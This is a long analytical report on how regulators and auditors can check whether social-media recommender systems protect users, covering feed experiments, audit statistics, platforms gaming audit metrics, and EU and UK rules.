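Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative, but did not change how they felt about the opposing party. A feed can therefore influence people in ways that a measure of polarisation misses.

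### Replaced rankings and added terms

None of these outside experiments subtracted a weighted penalty from a platform's own engagement score. Piccardi and colleagues moved every flagged post down, however engaging it was. Their method works like a regularisation term with damage of 1 for flagged posts, 0 for all others and a very large λ. The Challenge's two bridging rankings ordered posts without using engagement, though the platforms had already used it to pick the posts. Its other three methods were filters that swapped posts or added new ones. Milli and colleagues compared three objectives without changing users' feeds, and the chronological trials replaced engagement with the time of posting.

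Designers cannot use these experiments to set λ, because none of them tested the same penalty at several weights. The company tests on quality are closer to what designers need, but the published accounts report whether a term was present but not its weight.

The experiments also don't capture how creators would respond. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation further, because journalists and politicians would write more constructively to reach people. These writers might also learn to write insults that the classifier labels as compassionate.

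### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

An experiment in China did add a term to a live ranking score, in order to help people sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyse a campaign that a short-video platform with over 400 million daily users ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos for a random tenth of its users by

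score = usual score + b

where b is a positive bonus whose size the platform kept secret. Once a user had received one reminder, the bonus stopped.

The researchers compared 100,000 users from this tenth with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75 per cent more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 per cent more overall. Only 18 per cent of the first group had received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the second. If the campaign affected only the people who received a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use nearly doubled. Eight weeks later, late-night use in the first group was still 3.6 per cent higher, although the bonus had long since ended.

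Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned. Suppose the man in bed likes a certain comedian, but the app has rarely shown him celebrity videos. It has almost no record of how he responds to them, so it keeps showing him very few. The bonus puts the comedian's reminder in his feed. He watches to the end, and the app records a successful recommendation, but not that the video was about going to sleep. When the platform next updates its model, his feed includes more celebrity videos and more of what other celebrity fans watch, and he finds the app harder to put down.

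The feeds did change in roughly this way. The share of celebrity videos rose by 1.5 per cent during the campaign, and games, anime and sport also gained, while books, cars and news lost ground. The categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans had tended to see before the campaign. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the bonus didn't affect, stayed the same. Users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. didn't change their habits either, which suggests that the two groups were comparable.

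The increase in late-night use is well established, but the explanation is less certain because the researchers couldn't look inside the recommender. Games gained more than twice as much as celebrity videos, which is strange if the app was learning about users' interest in celebrities. People who stay up later may also see a different mix of videos because of the hour, so the new mix could be a result of the extra viewing as well as a cause. The theory predicts that the app would learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

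Whatever the mechanism, the bonus rewarded the wrong thing. It made reminders more likely to appear, and the platform treated that as a proxy for sleep. A term that counted minutes watched after a user's chosen bedtime would have shown within days that the campaign was harmful. The platform could also have kept responses to the reminders out of its training data, so that watching one didn't count as evidence that the user wanted more. Neither change would guarantee that people slept, but both would stop the app from counting a reminder as a success because it kept someone watching.

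Luo and colleagues also did not ask users how they felt. They describe the new feeds as better matched to people's tastes, and some viewers may have thought an extra half-hour with a favourite comedian was worth being tired the next morning. None of the experiments recorded when people fell asleep. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge came closest to measuring this kind of harm, because one of its five questions on well-being was whether people woke up feeling fresh and rested.

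## Checking from outside whether the interest is protected

An outsider who wants to know whether a recommender protects people's sleep has to check separately whether the term is in the objective, whether the deployed system uses it, and whether users are protected. The platform that ran the sleep reminders could have passed the first two checks by showing an auditor the bonus in its ranking formula and proving that the formula was live, but late-night use still went up.

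Suppose a video app's documents describe a penalty on minutes watched after the user's chosen bedtime. An engineer may have set the penalty's weight, λ, to zero while testing something else and forgotten to change it back, in which case the penalty has no effect on the feed. Even with λ set correctly, a user may watch until two in the morning because a new autoplay feature makes it harder to stop. A user may also sleep well without the penalty if their phone locks at midnight.

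### Reading the code

Published code is the most direct evidence of what a company has put in its objective. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined how much an outsider can learn from it. They studied the roughly 615,000 lines of code that were public after a 2025 update, which belong to an older system than the one whose coefficients X published in August 2026. Starting from the finished feed, they traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They found 13 places where this required something X hadn't released, including the ranking models, the definitions of labels such as "spam", and the coefficients. All 30 coefficients are 0.0 in the code because X sets the real values elsewhere, so an auditor could see which reactions the system predicted but not which ones raised a post's score.

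Some of the published code doesn't seem to run. The release includes training code for a classifier of abusive posts, left over from 2023, but nothing else in the release calls it. An auditor who only looked for a protective component would have given X credit for it. Mistaking unused code for live code can also count against a company. Abandoned code in the release refers to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, and Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that they would have reported such mechanisms as live if they hadn't checked.

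When X released new code in January 2026, it again withheld the coefficients, citing security, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, said that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. X has since published the coefficients, but the Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that published coefficients are useful only while the company keeps them up to date. Outsiders also can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

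### The baseline feed and decision robustness

A black-box audit uses only a system's inputs and outputs, so the company can keep its code secret. Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed one for rules that require a recommender to treat two users alike. A rule might require that medical advice about COVID-19 not depend on a user's politics. To check this without any real person's data, the auditor invents pairs of users who differ only in their politics, requests a feed for each, and compares the two.

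Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, compare a user's feed with a baseline feed instead of with another user's. The baseline is what the user would see if the platform did no filtering, which on Twitter could be posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The default baseline is a random draw from everything the user has agreed to see, such as friends' posts and pages they subscribe to. The platform may still add advertisements and suggested posts, as long as the feed it ranks stays similar enough to the baseline. One reason for this standard is that American free-speech law makes it hard for the state to define acceptable content for everyone.

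Their measure of similarity is decision robustness. It compares two hypothetical, identical copies of a user, one who sees the ranked feed and one who sees the baseline. Both then face the same choices, such as where to eat or whether to get vaccinated. The recommender is decision-robust if nobody could confidently tell from the copies' choices that the two feeds came from different sources.

The auditor can test the feeds' content without observing users' choices. In this thought experiment, the feeds can affect choices only through their content, so if the best test on the content can't detect a difference, no test on the choices can either. Cen and Shah describe the audit as a check on the "most gullible user", who learns as much from the feed as anyone could. Someone who skims the headlines or has already made up their mind would react less.

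### The test and its guarantee

Suppose each feed has 30 videos, and the auditor scores every video from 0 to 10 for how strongly it encourages weight loss. The ranked feed averages 5 and the baseline averages 4. The auditor assumes at first that both feeds are random draws from the same source, and gives up that assumption only if the difference is too large to be chance. With one feature and bell-shaped scores, the platform fails if

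d²/σ² > 2k/m

Here d is the difference between the averages, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and m is the number of videos in each feed. The cutoff k depends on how often the auditor is willing to fail a compliant platform. If that rate is 5 per cent, k is 3.84 and the right-hand side is 0.256. If σ is 1, the left-hand side is 1 and the platform fails. If σ is 2, the left-hand side is 0.25 and the platform narrowly passes.

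When the auditor measures several features, the calculation replaces 1/σ² with Fisher information, which measures how precisely the posts reveal their source. The 2023 version of the audit does the calculation twice, once with each feed's spread, and fails the platform if either result is over the limit.

If the two feeds come from the same source, the audit guarantees that the chance of wrongly failing the platform settles at or below the chosen rate as the feeds get longer. No other reasonable test catches more violations at that rate when there is a single feature, but with several features the audit only approximates the best test.

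A pass is much weaker evidence. In the example with 30 videos, a real difference of half a standard deviation would pass about half the time. With 3,000 videos, a difference of one-twentieth of a standard deviation would be enough to fail. How much harm the audit permits therefore depends on the number of videos the auditor collects as well as the false-alarm rate.

Checking more users has a similar effect. If the auditor tests 1,000 users and wants to keep the overall chance of a false accusation at 5 per cent, the permitted difference for each user has to rise from about 0.5 to 1.05 standard deviations. The audit would still catch a platform that shifted everybody's feed by half a standard deviation, because random variation would almost certainly push at least one of the 1,000 over the limit. But a platform that shifted only one girl's feed, by a full standard deviation, would pass more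 often than not.

The test also treats a feed as a set of independent draws, which real feeds aren't. X, for example, ranks an author's second and third posts lower. Under this assumption, the order of the videos doesn't affect the result, so an app could put all its diet videos at the top. The choice of features matters even more. If the auditor scores videos only by topic, a feed full of cliffhangers could match a baseline of calm videos on the same topics without leaving the man in bed any better off.

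### When passing the audit costs nothing

Cen and Shah define the cost of regulation as the platform's highest possible reward from any feed, minus its highest possible reward from a feed that passes the check. The reward can be engagement, revenue or whatever else the platform maximises. They prove that the cost can be zero. This requires some feature of the feed that doesn't affect the reward but that the platform can use to make the two feeds harder to tell apart. The feed must also be finite, and the catalogue must be rich enough to build the feed the platform needs.

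Variety can be such a feature. Suppose a rule requires the app to show similar diet content to teenage girls and boys, but the app earns most when the scores average 5 for girls and 4 for boys. With a standard deviation of 1, the app fails the audit, as in the earlier example. If it mixes in videos with higher and lower scores until the standard deviation is 2, it passes with the same averages. If earnings depend only on the averages, the app earns just as much as before. Cen and Shah conclude that the audit gives platforms an incentive to vary content even though it doesn't explicitly require variety, which might bring the interests of platforms and regulators closer together.

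That is true of political news, where a wider spread may mean that people on each side see some of the other side's sources. For diet videos, a wider spread could be very harmful. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of girls' videos that score above 8 rises from about 0.1 per cent to nearly 7 per cent. The app has passed by showing girls many more extreme videos, along with more harmless ones to balance them. The assumption about earnings is also doubtful. Platforms rank feeds because some mixtures hold attention better than others.

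The result is weaker when the platform's feed is compared with a baseline. The 2023 paper repeats the proof, which relies on adding variety to both feeds, but a platform can't change the spread of a baseline drawn from accounts the user follows. In the paper's simulations, the baseline scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each feed has 30 posts, and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, which gives a limit of 0.61. If the platform's feed averages 1, the calculation that uses the baseline's spread gives at least 1, apart from sampling error, however varied that feed is. At smaller differences, such as 0.5, slightly more variety does help the feed pass.

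### A baseline the user would be better without

Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework won't stop a platform from showing conspiracy theories to a user who enjoys them, because her baseline feed will contain them and the rule keeps the ranked feed close to that baseline. They recommend using the audit alongside other rules, and argue that it still shifts some power from platforms to users.

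The problem is worse for a platform that is trying to help. A girl with an eating disorder might follow dozens of accounts about losing weight, so her baseline averages 6 on the diet scale. If a regularisation term brings her ranked feed down to 4 and the standard deviation is 2, the test gives 4/4 = 1, far above the limit of 0.256, and the platform fails. It would pass if it removed the term and left her average at 6. Views of untrustworthy content went up in the trials of largely chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, which suggests that this could happen on real platforms too.

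One remedy would be to fail a platform only when its feed is worse than the baseline, for example when it has a higher diet score. The statistics would be easy to change, but somebody would have to decide which direction is worse for each feature. The user-driven baseline was meant to avoid that decision, but the decision is worth making for diet videos shown to a girl with an eating disorder.

### Control groups that last

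A control group is the best way to find out whether a term protects people, because it lets platforms compare similar users with and without the term. Without the users who didn't get the bonus, nobody would have known that the sleep reminders backfired. Luo and colleagues conclude from their experiment that platforms should judge such interventions by their long-term effects on the whole system rather than by the campaign's immediate results.

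*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, found at least seven platforms that run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically last four months. But participants agreed that it would be infeasible to run experiments long enough to observe the outcomes they care about most. They usually run short experiments and extrapolate.

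*Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) proposes a "universal holdout", a group of users who don't receive the platform's product changes for six or twelve months, except those it would be unethical to withhold. Outsiders would also get access to the product teams' goals and the results of each experiment, including measures of harm. The holdout would show whether the combined changes had made people worse off. It couldn't isolate the effect of one term, so an auditor checking a term meant to protect sleep would also need a group for whom only that term was switched off. The holdout also can't reveal harm that the product was already doing before the changes, because its users keep that earlier version.

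Users in the two groups also affect each other. Suppose a sleep term cuts late viewing from 60 minutes to 40. Users with the term now send their friends fewer videos at night, so viewing in the control group falls to 50. The measured benefit is then 10 minutes, but the real one is 20. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes this bias at Kuaishou. To reduce it, Kuaishou tested sorting users into clusters who mostly share with one another and giving everyone in a cluster the same version.

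All of this depends on the company's cooperation. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that platform-run experiments concentrate the power to experiment within the platforms, while independent researchers can observe and change much less on closed platforms. An auditor would need to choose the outcome measure, or at least see every result, because a company that picks its own measure can pick one that looks good.

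### Proofs about a hidden model

With cryptography, an outsider can check what a company is running without seeing it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs in a system called ZKAudit. The company first publishes a fingerprint of its training data and model, which would no longer match if it changed either. It then proves that training on that data produced that model. After that, an auditor can ask any question that a computer could answer from the data and the model, and the company returns the answer with a proof that it is correct.

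The researchers tried this on a small film recommender trained on about 900,000 MovieLens ratings. One audit checked whether the system was suppressing a film by comparing the film's rank with those of randomly chosen others. Estimating the rank to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while estimating it to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. A second audit, which measured what would change if the company trained the model differently, required two proofs of training and cost $8,456.

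That is roughly half a cent per rating for each training run. At the same rate, a proof for a billion video views would have cost nearly $5 million in 2024, and large platforms retrain often. The method also reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect whether the company has manipulated the training data.

A company can prove that one model passed an audit and then serve users a different one. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests attaching a proof to each result, so that users can confirm the result came from the audited model. The auditor also needs test data that the company hasn't seen. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built a model that was certified as over 99 per cent accurate on test data its maker had already seen, but was less than 30 per cent accurate on new data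 of the same kind.

For a regularisation term, these proofs could establish that a company trained its ranker with a given λ and that the same ranker produced a particular feed. But the feed also depends on other components, such as the filters, settings and outside services that Bekavac and Mayer couldn't trace at X, and each would need its own proof. Even if a company proved every step of the sleep-reminder campaign, it could still be keeping people awake.

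### What auditors did under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) studies four reports from the first round, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The paper compares how the auditors checked the same three sets of rules, on control over recommendations, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive data.

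The auditors used very different evidence to check the rule that users must be able to change how a recommender works for them. For YouTube, they compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options had an influence, but the study found no measurement of how much. For Facebook and Instagram, they checked that the options were available and easy to reach, which doesn't show whether using them changes the feed. The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical, although the services are different.

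KPMG, TikTok's auditor, stated that it couldn't determine whether the options offered to users had properly altered the recommendations throughout the audit period, because it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender systems. When a recommender keeps retraining, a user's choice may take effect on the day of the inspection but not a month later.

The reports on minors are similarly uneven. The law bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Meta's auditor took this to mean relying on the age the user had entered, which would miss a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20. YouTube's auditor wrote that the company distinguished minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but the public report gave no figures or method.

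Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of the evidence, while other platforms received positive ones on evidence no stronger. If that pattern continues, auditors will have a reason to admit less. But the study covers only four reports, and the researchers saw only the public versions. The confidential annexes may contain further tests, and later rounds of audits may be better.

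Part of the problem is that the auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. These work well for a ledger, which stays the same until somebody changes it. They also depend on what the company tells the auditor. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research on TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. For accounts that had never posted a comment, the explanation for 34 per cent of videos was "You commented on similar videos".

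One proposal is to add tests with simulated users. To check advertising to minors, an auditor could create one set of accounts aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25, give both the same interests, and have them watch videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days. If the younger accounts didn't get significantly fewer advertisements matching their interests than the older accounts, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

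That last step is a mistake. A test with too few accounts may find no significant difference even when one exists, so a compliant platform could fail. Cen and Shah's audit has the opposite bias, since too little data helps the platform pass. A better version would compare the younger accounts with others of the same age that had shown no interests. If the platform isn't profiling minors, the two groups should get similar advertisements. The auditor could set in advance how large a difference to tolerate and how many accounts are needed to detect it.

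Simulated users could also test a bedtime setting. An auditor could set a midnight bedtime on half the accounts, keep them all scrolling until 2 a.m., and compare what the app recommends after midnight. Repeating the test every week would show whether the deployed feed still responds to the setting after each update. It wouldn't show whether real people go to sleep, because the auditor decides when a simulated user stops watching.

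## When the platform optimises the audit metric

A platform can prepare for any test it can predict. In 2024 Japanese regulators judged Meta's efforts against scam advertisements by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation, published by Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams they found. In one memo, staff reported fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

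Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company removes these scams from its platforms as well as from the library, so users benefit too. Even if that is true, the regulators' count would still mislead them. If their searches turned up one scam in ten, deleting every result would bring the count to zero and leave 90 per cent of the scams in place. In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had repeatedly failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had gathered billions of views in the EU (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*).

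The general problem is known as Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An audit metric, the score an auditor uses to judge a platform, becomes a target as soon as it is published.

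### A feed that passes and is entirely harmful

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, ask when such a score can still guarantee that users see less harm. In their model, a platform can present the same content in several variants. A video that promotes anorexia might appear with a blunt caption or with one about wellness. The auditor groups variants with the same meaning into a class, and a detector gives each variant a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks. The platform decides what share of its recommendations each variant gets. It passes if

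M = Σ (share of variant v × score of variant v) ≤ τ

where τ (tau) is the budget, the highest average score the auditor will accept. Harmful exposure, H, is the share of recommendations that really are harmful.

Their main example has four harmless items and three harmful classes. Each harmful class has an original variant and a disguised one that does the same harm:

| Class | Score of original | Score of disguised variant | Highest score in class |
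|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Harmful 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Harmful 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Four harmless items | 0.05 to 0.14 | none | 0.05 to 0.14 |

The disguised variants are also worth slightly more to the platform than the originals, and all the harmful variants are worth more than the harmless items. With a budget of 0.20, the most profitable feed consists entirely of the first disguised variant, so every recommendation is harmful. The platform still passes because the feed's average score is 0.15. Halving the budget to 0.10 doesn't help, because the platform can switch to the second disguised variant. The statistical test that compares a feed with a baseline has the same weakness if its features come from a detector that a new caption can fool.

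### Manipulation invariance and certification

Burnat and Davidson want an audit metric to have two properties. The first is manipulation invariance, which means the score depends only on how much of each class the platform shows, not on which variants it picks. The raw detector score lacks this property whenever two variants in a class score differently.

The second property is certification. A metric certifies harm if the auditor can name two numbers, γ and β, such that

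H ≤ γM + β

whatever the platform does. This is easy to satisfy with useless numbers, since H can't exceed 1 and any metric therefore qualifies with β = 1. A useful certificate has to give a ceiling below 1 for a platform that meets the budget, and the auditor has to publish it before seeing the platform's feed.

### Giving every variant the highest score in its class

The proposed fix, called the semantic envelope, gives each variant the highest score of any variant in its class. Both versions of the first harmful video now score 0.95, so the platform gains nothing by changing the caption.

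The ceiling follows from the lowest score a harmful variant can now have, 0.85. If harmful items make up a share H of the feed, they alone add at least 0.85H to the average. The average can't exceed 0.20, so H is at most 0.20/0.85 = 0.235. Under the raw score, the lowest harmful variant has 0.10, and the same calculation gives 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, which sets no limit because a share can't exceed 1.

An auditor could also give every variant its class average, which would be invariant too. With a budget of 0.20, the three methods compare as follows:

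| Scoring method | Lowest score for harmful content | Ceiling on harmful exposure | Harmful exposure in the platform's best feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw detector score | 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Class average | 0.475 | 0.421 | 0.146 |
| Highest in class | 0.85 | 0.235 | 0.074 |

The platform stays well below 0.235 in the last row because its harmless items use up part of the budget. In its best feed, the harmless item that scores 0.14 makes up 92.6 per cent and the first harmful video makes up 7.4 per cent.

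The smallest cautious repair gives every variant in a class the highest score the detector gave any of them. "Cautious" means that no variant's score falls below the one the detector gave it. In the first class, the original must therefore keep at least 0.95, and invariance requires the disguised variant to have the same score. A score above 0.95 would use up more of the budget for no reason.

The class average is less cautious, since it gives a score of 0.55 to a video that the detector rated 0.95. It is also easier to dilute. If the platform made nine disguised versions and the auditor accepted them all into the class, the average would drop to 0.23, while the highest score would stay at 0.95.

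### What the guarantee depends on

Burnat and Davidson ran the same comparison on 500 randomly generated catalogues. The most profitable feed was entirely harmful under raw scores in every catalogue, and on average 11.6 per cent harmful under the repaired scores. The size of this gap is weak evidence about real platforms, because the researchers gave every harmful class a profitable, low-scoring disguise. In another test, they used hateful sentences from HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate-speech detectors. Harmful exposure fell from 47 to 17 per cent, but they made up the detector scores using a rule. Nobody has yet measured how often harmful videos on a real platform have a disguised version that users like as much as the original.

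The proof depends on the classes, but not on these tests. Auditors would publish a list of changes that leave the meaning intact, such as a new spelling or caption, have people check pairs of variants, and link the pairs that pass. Links can form chains. A video promoting anorexia might resemble one about strict dieting, which might resemble one about recovery, so a single class could contain both the anorexia video and the recovery video. Stricter linking avoids this but can reopen the loophole. In a smaller example, a stricter threshold separated the two versions of one harmful video, and the lowest harmful score fell from 0.85 to 0.10, which would bring the ceiling back to 2.0.

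The detector also has to recognise at least one version of each harmful video. If a community invents slang that is new to the detector, every variant in that class might score below 0.05, and the ceiling becomes 0.20/0.05 = 4. Burnat and Davidson would report such classes separately as uncertified. That is honest, but it leaves users unprotected against the content the detector handles worst, and a platform could shift its recommendations towards that content.

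The chance of a wrong label adds directly to the ceiling on expected harmful exposure. Suppose the lowest harmful score is 0.90 and each variant has up to an 18 per cent chance of a wrong label. The ceiling then rises from 0.20/0.90 = 0.222 to 0.222 + 0.18 = 0.402. The limit on labelling errors must hold for every variant, not just on average, because even if reviewers are right about 99 variants out of 100, a platform can fill its feed with the one they mislabelled.

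A more basic difficulty is that the auditor needs to know which classes are harmful to calculate the lowest harmful score. An auditor who knew this for every class could ignore the detector and count the share of recommendations from harmful classes. The envelope is therefore most useful when people can label only a sample of classes and the detector has to cover the rest. But then 0.85 is an estimate from the sample, so the ceiling of 0.235 is no longer certain.

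### The cost to harmless content

The repair can also penalise harmless videos. Suppose a charity's video about recovering from anorexia has three thumbnails. Two score 0.05, but the third shows bathroom scales and scores 0.70, so the envelope gives all three 0.70. If everything else in the feed scores 0.05, videos like this one can fill at most 23 per cent of it without exceeding a budget of 0.20, even though nothing in the feed is harmful. A platform close to its budget would have a reason to drop recovery videos altogether, even for a girl who had asked to see them.

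Burnat and Davidson's tests couldn't detect this drawback because every harmless class they included had either a single variant or the same low score throughout.

This drawback is partly avoidable, because the proof of the ceiling uses only the scores of harmful classes. An auditor could keep the raw scores for any class that people have confirmed to be harmless. The platform could then improve its score by choosing the thumbnail without the scales, which would hurt nobody. Burnat and Davidson estimate that checking 20 variants, with three judgements on each, would take about an hour of reviewers' time. But if the reviewers mistake a harmful class for a harmless one, the platform can again exploit its low-scoring variants.

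### Moving the harm somewhere else

The guarantee covers only the choice among variants that the auditor has listed. It doesn't cover a platform that lobbies over which changes belong on the list, generates new kinds of variant, or interferes with the labels or the detector. It also doesn't account for sampling error or users who move to another platform.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions*, use the term "gaming displacement" for what happens when a rule blocks one profitable behaviour but leaves a similar one open. For example, Meta's documents show that when Taiwan required the company to verify advertisers, scams there fell, but Meta's systems showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead. In one document, Meta acknowledged that the harm would move with the revenue. A platform could similarly shift harm from one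 user interest to another. As the incomplete-objective theorem suggests, an app held to a strict score for diet videos could make up the lost engagement by showing more cliffhangers at midnight.

### Keeping the test secret

A platform can't prepare for a measure it doesn't know about. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies audits in which a platform gives the auditor different answers from those it gives users. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair and, using prior knowledge of the task, whether they look honest. The paper proves that a platform that knows both checks can always pass them, provided some set of answers does. It recommends that auditors collect their own labelled examples and keep them private.

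It is hard to keep an audit secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulators usually have to give platforms notice of an audit, and Meta learned from the searches themselves what to delete. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows how few answers a platform may need to change once it knows the questions. Suppose an audit compares a system's approval rates for two groups of 200 people. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so changing two of the 400 answers hides a one-point gap. If the auditor independently knew the right answers to 20 of the questions, it would have only about a 10 per cent chance of catching the platform.

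Godinot and colleagues' defence makes the platform answer many more questions than the auditor will check. The auditor then uses cryptography to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which ones. A deceptive platform has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes it easier to catch. The method needs the platform's cooperation and was worked out for yes-or-no decisions, not for feeds. It also assumes an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers the case where the platform and an auditor collude.

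Hidden questions wouldn't catch the platform in Burnat and Davidson's model, because it shows the auditor the same disguised videos that it shows everyone else. A secret detector would be a better defence, but a company can fairly object to a fine based on a score it wasn't allowed to see. An auditor could publish the definition of harm and keep only the detector and the test accounts secret.

### Several measures at once

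*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes requiring a system to pass each of several measures separately, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. For a feed, one measure might use a video's captions, another the video itself, and a third the share of users who report it.

This makes gaming harder but doesn't rule it out. Suppose two detectors each miss a fifth of harmful videos, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss only 4 per cent. That would be a large improvement if the platform picked videos at random, but a platform that optimises its score can recommend mostly from the harmful videos that both detectors miss. If all the measures are public, the platform can also search for a feed that passes every one. Adding measures helps most when their errors differ and at least one measure is unpredictable.

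### Asking the people who use the feed

A distressing video is still distressing with a new caption, so users can report it in a survey even if the detector misses it. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, reported that 73 per cent of children aged 11 to 17 had encountered harmful content in a four-week period. That figure had changed little since the law's protections for children took effect in July 2025. About a third of those children remembered seeing it while scrolling their feeds. TikTok and YouTube had told Ofcom that their feeds were already safe for children and had committed to no significant changes. The survey gave Ofcom independent evidence against that claim.

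Surveys are less useful for finding out what went wrong. Children may forget what they saw, and some, such as a girl absorbed in diet videos, may not recognise it as harmful. Yes-or-no answers also don't measure partial progress, because a child who used to see forty harmful videos a month and now sees twenty still answers yes. And the answers don't show which part of a recommender to change. Ofcom is considering remote inspections, which would let it watch platforms' algorithms and moderation systems at work.

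Platforms can also optimise for a survey's results if those results lead to fines. They already run surveys inside their feeds and can choose whom to ask and when, so a regulator would do better to recruit its own respondents. It should also keep their names from the platform, which could otherwise clean up those children's feeds and leave everyone else's unchanged.

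## Writing the protection into law and deciding who sets the weight

Ofcom's survey found that most children were still coming across harmful content, but a bad survey result doesn't break any law. A regulator can act on it only if the platform has a legal duty that it has neglected. Lawmakers can write that duty in at least five ways. For late-night viewing, the rules might look like this:

| Kind of rule | Example | What an enforcer must be able to check |
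|---|---|---|
| Prescribed weight | Each predicted minute of viewing after bedtime lowers a video's score by 0.4 | The live formula and the scales of both quantities |
| Cap on a measured harm | Users watch no more than 10 minutes past their chosen bedtime on average | Viewing times for a representative sample of users |
| Declared term | The platform publishes what it penalises, how strongly and with what result | Whether the live system matches the declaration |
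| Forbidden signal | The ranker may not use viewing time | Which data reach the ranker, directly or indirectly |
| Switch | Users can turn off personalised recommendations | Whether the switch is easy to find, lasts and changes the feed |

A prescribed weight means little unless the law also fixes the units, and it goes out of date quickly. X changed its coefficients within four months of publishing them, and no legislature could keep up. None of the laws and proposals described below prescribes a numerical weight.

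Under a cap, the engineers choose the formula and the enforcer judges them by what happens to users. The enforcer needs figures that the platform can't manipulate, a margin for random variation, and a decision on whether the limit applies to each user or only to the average. It also has to separate the feed's effect from other causes, such as a World Cup in a distant time zone, which will keep people up late whatever their apps recommend.

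A duty to declare λ is probably the easiest rule to pass, because lawmakers only have to punish false statements and don't have to agree on what counts as harm. But a platform could comply by truthfully declaring that its λ is zero.

Bans on signals are simple to write, but it is hard to close every loophole. Suppose an app may not record viewing time. If its server sent one video at 23:10:00 and the next at 23:10:45, anyone who sees those times can work out that the user spent 45 seconds on the first. A ban therefore has to cover data from which engineers could reconstruct the signal. But a ban that is too broad can also block data the app needs to protect users. To notice that five of the last 50 videos a girl saw were diet videos, the app needs a record of what she watched. Lawmakers could let platforms use such records to lower a video's score but not to raise it.

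A switch leaves the decision to the user, and an auditor can test it with simulated accounts. But it protects only the people who use it, and someone watching videos in bed after midnight is unlikely to open their settings.

### What EU law requires now

The Digital Services Act is binding law. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from the smallest companies, to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommenders and why. This is a weak form of declaration, because a platform can list viewing time as a criterion without giving its coefficient. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Users can switch to that option, but neither article limits what the platform may maximise for people who keep the default feed.

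Articles 34 and 35 go further, but apply only to the largest platforms. These platforms must assess how the design of their recommenders contributes to systemic risks, including risks to minors and to people's well-being, and then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. Article 35 lists changing the recommender as one possible measure. The law can therefore cover the recommender's objective, but it lets the company propose the remedy first.

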